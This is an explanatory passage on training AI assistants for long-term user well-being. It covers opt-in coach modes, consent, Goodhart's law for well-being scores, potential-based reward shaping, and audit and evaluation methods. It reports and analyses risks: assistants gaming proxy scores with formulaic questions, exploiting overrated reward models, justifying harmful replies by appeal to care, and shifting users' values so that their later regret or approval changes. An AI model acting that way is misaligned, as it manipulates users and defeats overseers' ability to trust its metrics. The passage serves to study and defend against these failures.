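Developers could train assistants to improve users' lives, rather than only checking them after training. Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. Ordinary training would remain the default for tasks such as coding. In the new mode, users could choose a *concierge* that carries out requests, a *collaborator* that thinks with them, or a *coach* that challenges them. If the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it or leave the mode.

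In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, propose a broader aim. They think safety research has concentrated on preventing harm, and they want a second programme that aims at human and ecological flourishing. They accept that such systems could become paternalistic by hiding their values and presenting pressure as kindness, so they argue that users and communities should decide what a system pursues. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her act on her higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those goals.

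Opting in does change the moral position. If the café user had chosen a coach, a lecture about savings would be much less of an override, because she would have asked for that kind of challenge. Dworkin's second condition for paternalism, lack of consent, might not hold. But her consent would cover only what she could foresee. Someone who turns on the coach at breakfast may object to it at midnight, which again raises the question of which self to trust. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults, labels and interface design can steer users' choice of mode, and want these audited too.

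Reversibility protects the user from advice she dislikes, since she can switch the mode off, but it protects her less from advice that has changed her mind. She may no longer want to switch it off, and doing so wouldn't restore her original values. She also can't overrule an omission she never notices.

A system's stated reasons help most when the user can check them. "You told me you want to stay solvent, and you have two months of savings" lets the user correct a fact or say that her priorities have changed. "I'm saying this because I care about your growth" gives her nothing to check. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, models trained to win approval justified harmful replies by appealing to users' well-being, so a kind reason is not evidence of a good objective.

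### Does a well-being score escape Goodhart's law?

Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good reply on any one evening, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the relationship. They describe three ways to train an assistant to account for this cumulative effect, from least to most expensive.

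The easiest method is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. This method is vulnerable to causal Goodhart, because an assistant could learn to end every reply with "How might he see it?", which would raise the score even if the question no longer made anyone think. The researchers say that such features need validation against real outcomes, but a feature that predicts those outcomes before training may stop predicting them once the assistant produces it in every conversation.

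The next option is to train a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and to use its predictions as rewards along the way. To avoid changing what counts as the best behaviour, the developers can use *potential-based shaping*. If Φ(s) is the predicted outcome at stage s of the conversation, the assistant receives an extra reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. (This is the version without discounting of later rewards.) Suppose the predictions for three stages are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and developers set Φ to 0 at the end. The extra rewards are then

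(0.6 − 0.4) + (0.5 − 0.6) + (0 − 0.5) = −0.4.

The middle terms cancel, so the total is −0.4 whatever the assistant does after the first stage. The assistant gets earlier feedback without a new reason to prefer one conversation to another. For the same reason, shaping can't correct a mistaken final score, as Anderson and colleagues recognise. If developers use the predictions as the final score instead, the assistant can look for conversations that the model scores too highly, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

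The most expensive method is to compare whole conversations by what users report later, such as whether they feel less regret. This is a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up, but regret can fall because a user made a good decision or because the assistant convinced her that she never had a real alternative. A life-satisfaction score can rise because her life has improved or because she now expects less from it. Carroll and colleagues' objection to relying on later approval also applies here, and a longer delay gives the assistant more time to change the user before she answers.

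Goodhart's law applies to well-being scores too. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise, and Anderson and colleagues would use several goals with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. These measures should slow proxy failure and make it easier to notice, though someone still has to decide how to weight the goals.

Reliable checking depends heavily on keeping some measures out of training. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-up surveys first for evaluation and later, where validated, as training signals. A survey used for training is no longer an independent check, so the company would then need another measure that the assistant has never been trained to raise. An outside auditor could choose this measure and change it from time to time.

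The opt-in creates a further difficulty for evaluation, because people who choose a well-being mode may already differ from those who don't. A company can get around this by advertising the mode to a random half of its users. Suppose 30% of that half switch it on, compared with 10% of the other half, and average well-being is 0.02 standard deviations higher in the first half. The effect on people whom the advertisement persuaded is then about

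0.02 / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1 standard deviations,

provided that the advertisement affects well-being only by getting people to use the mode. This would preserve every user's choice and still give the company a fair comparison.

The table applies each method to system C.

| Method | A claim about C that it could test | What C could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | The café user wants warnings about money as well as short answers | The questions may have given her the idea |
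| Sealed prediction | She will want the warning after reading about three failed cafés | She may be mistaken even then |
| Delayed-outcome trial | Users who get the warning are more often solvent a year later | It may have harmed her in particular |
| Disclosure of inferences | C is right that she has no savings | C may use conclusions that it doesn't show her |
| Scripted test | C leaves the decision about her job to her | Real conversations may differ from the script |
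| Access to data | C's warnings reach some groups more than others | The data may not show whether she was better off |
| Well-being follow-up | Users of a coach mode report less regret | C may have changed what they regret |
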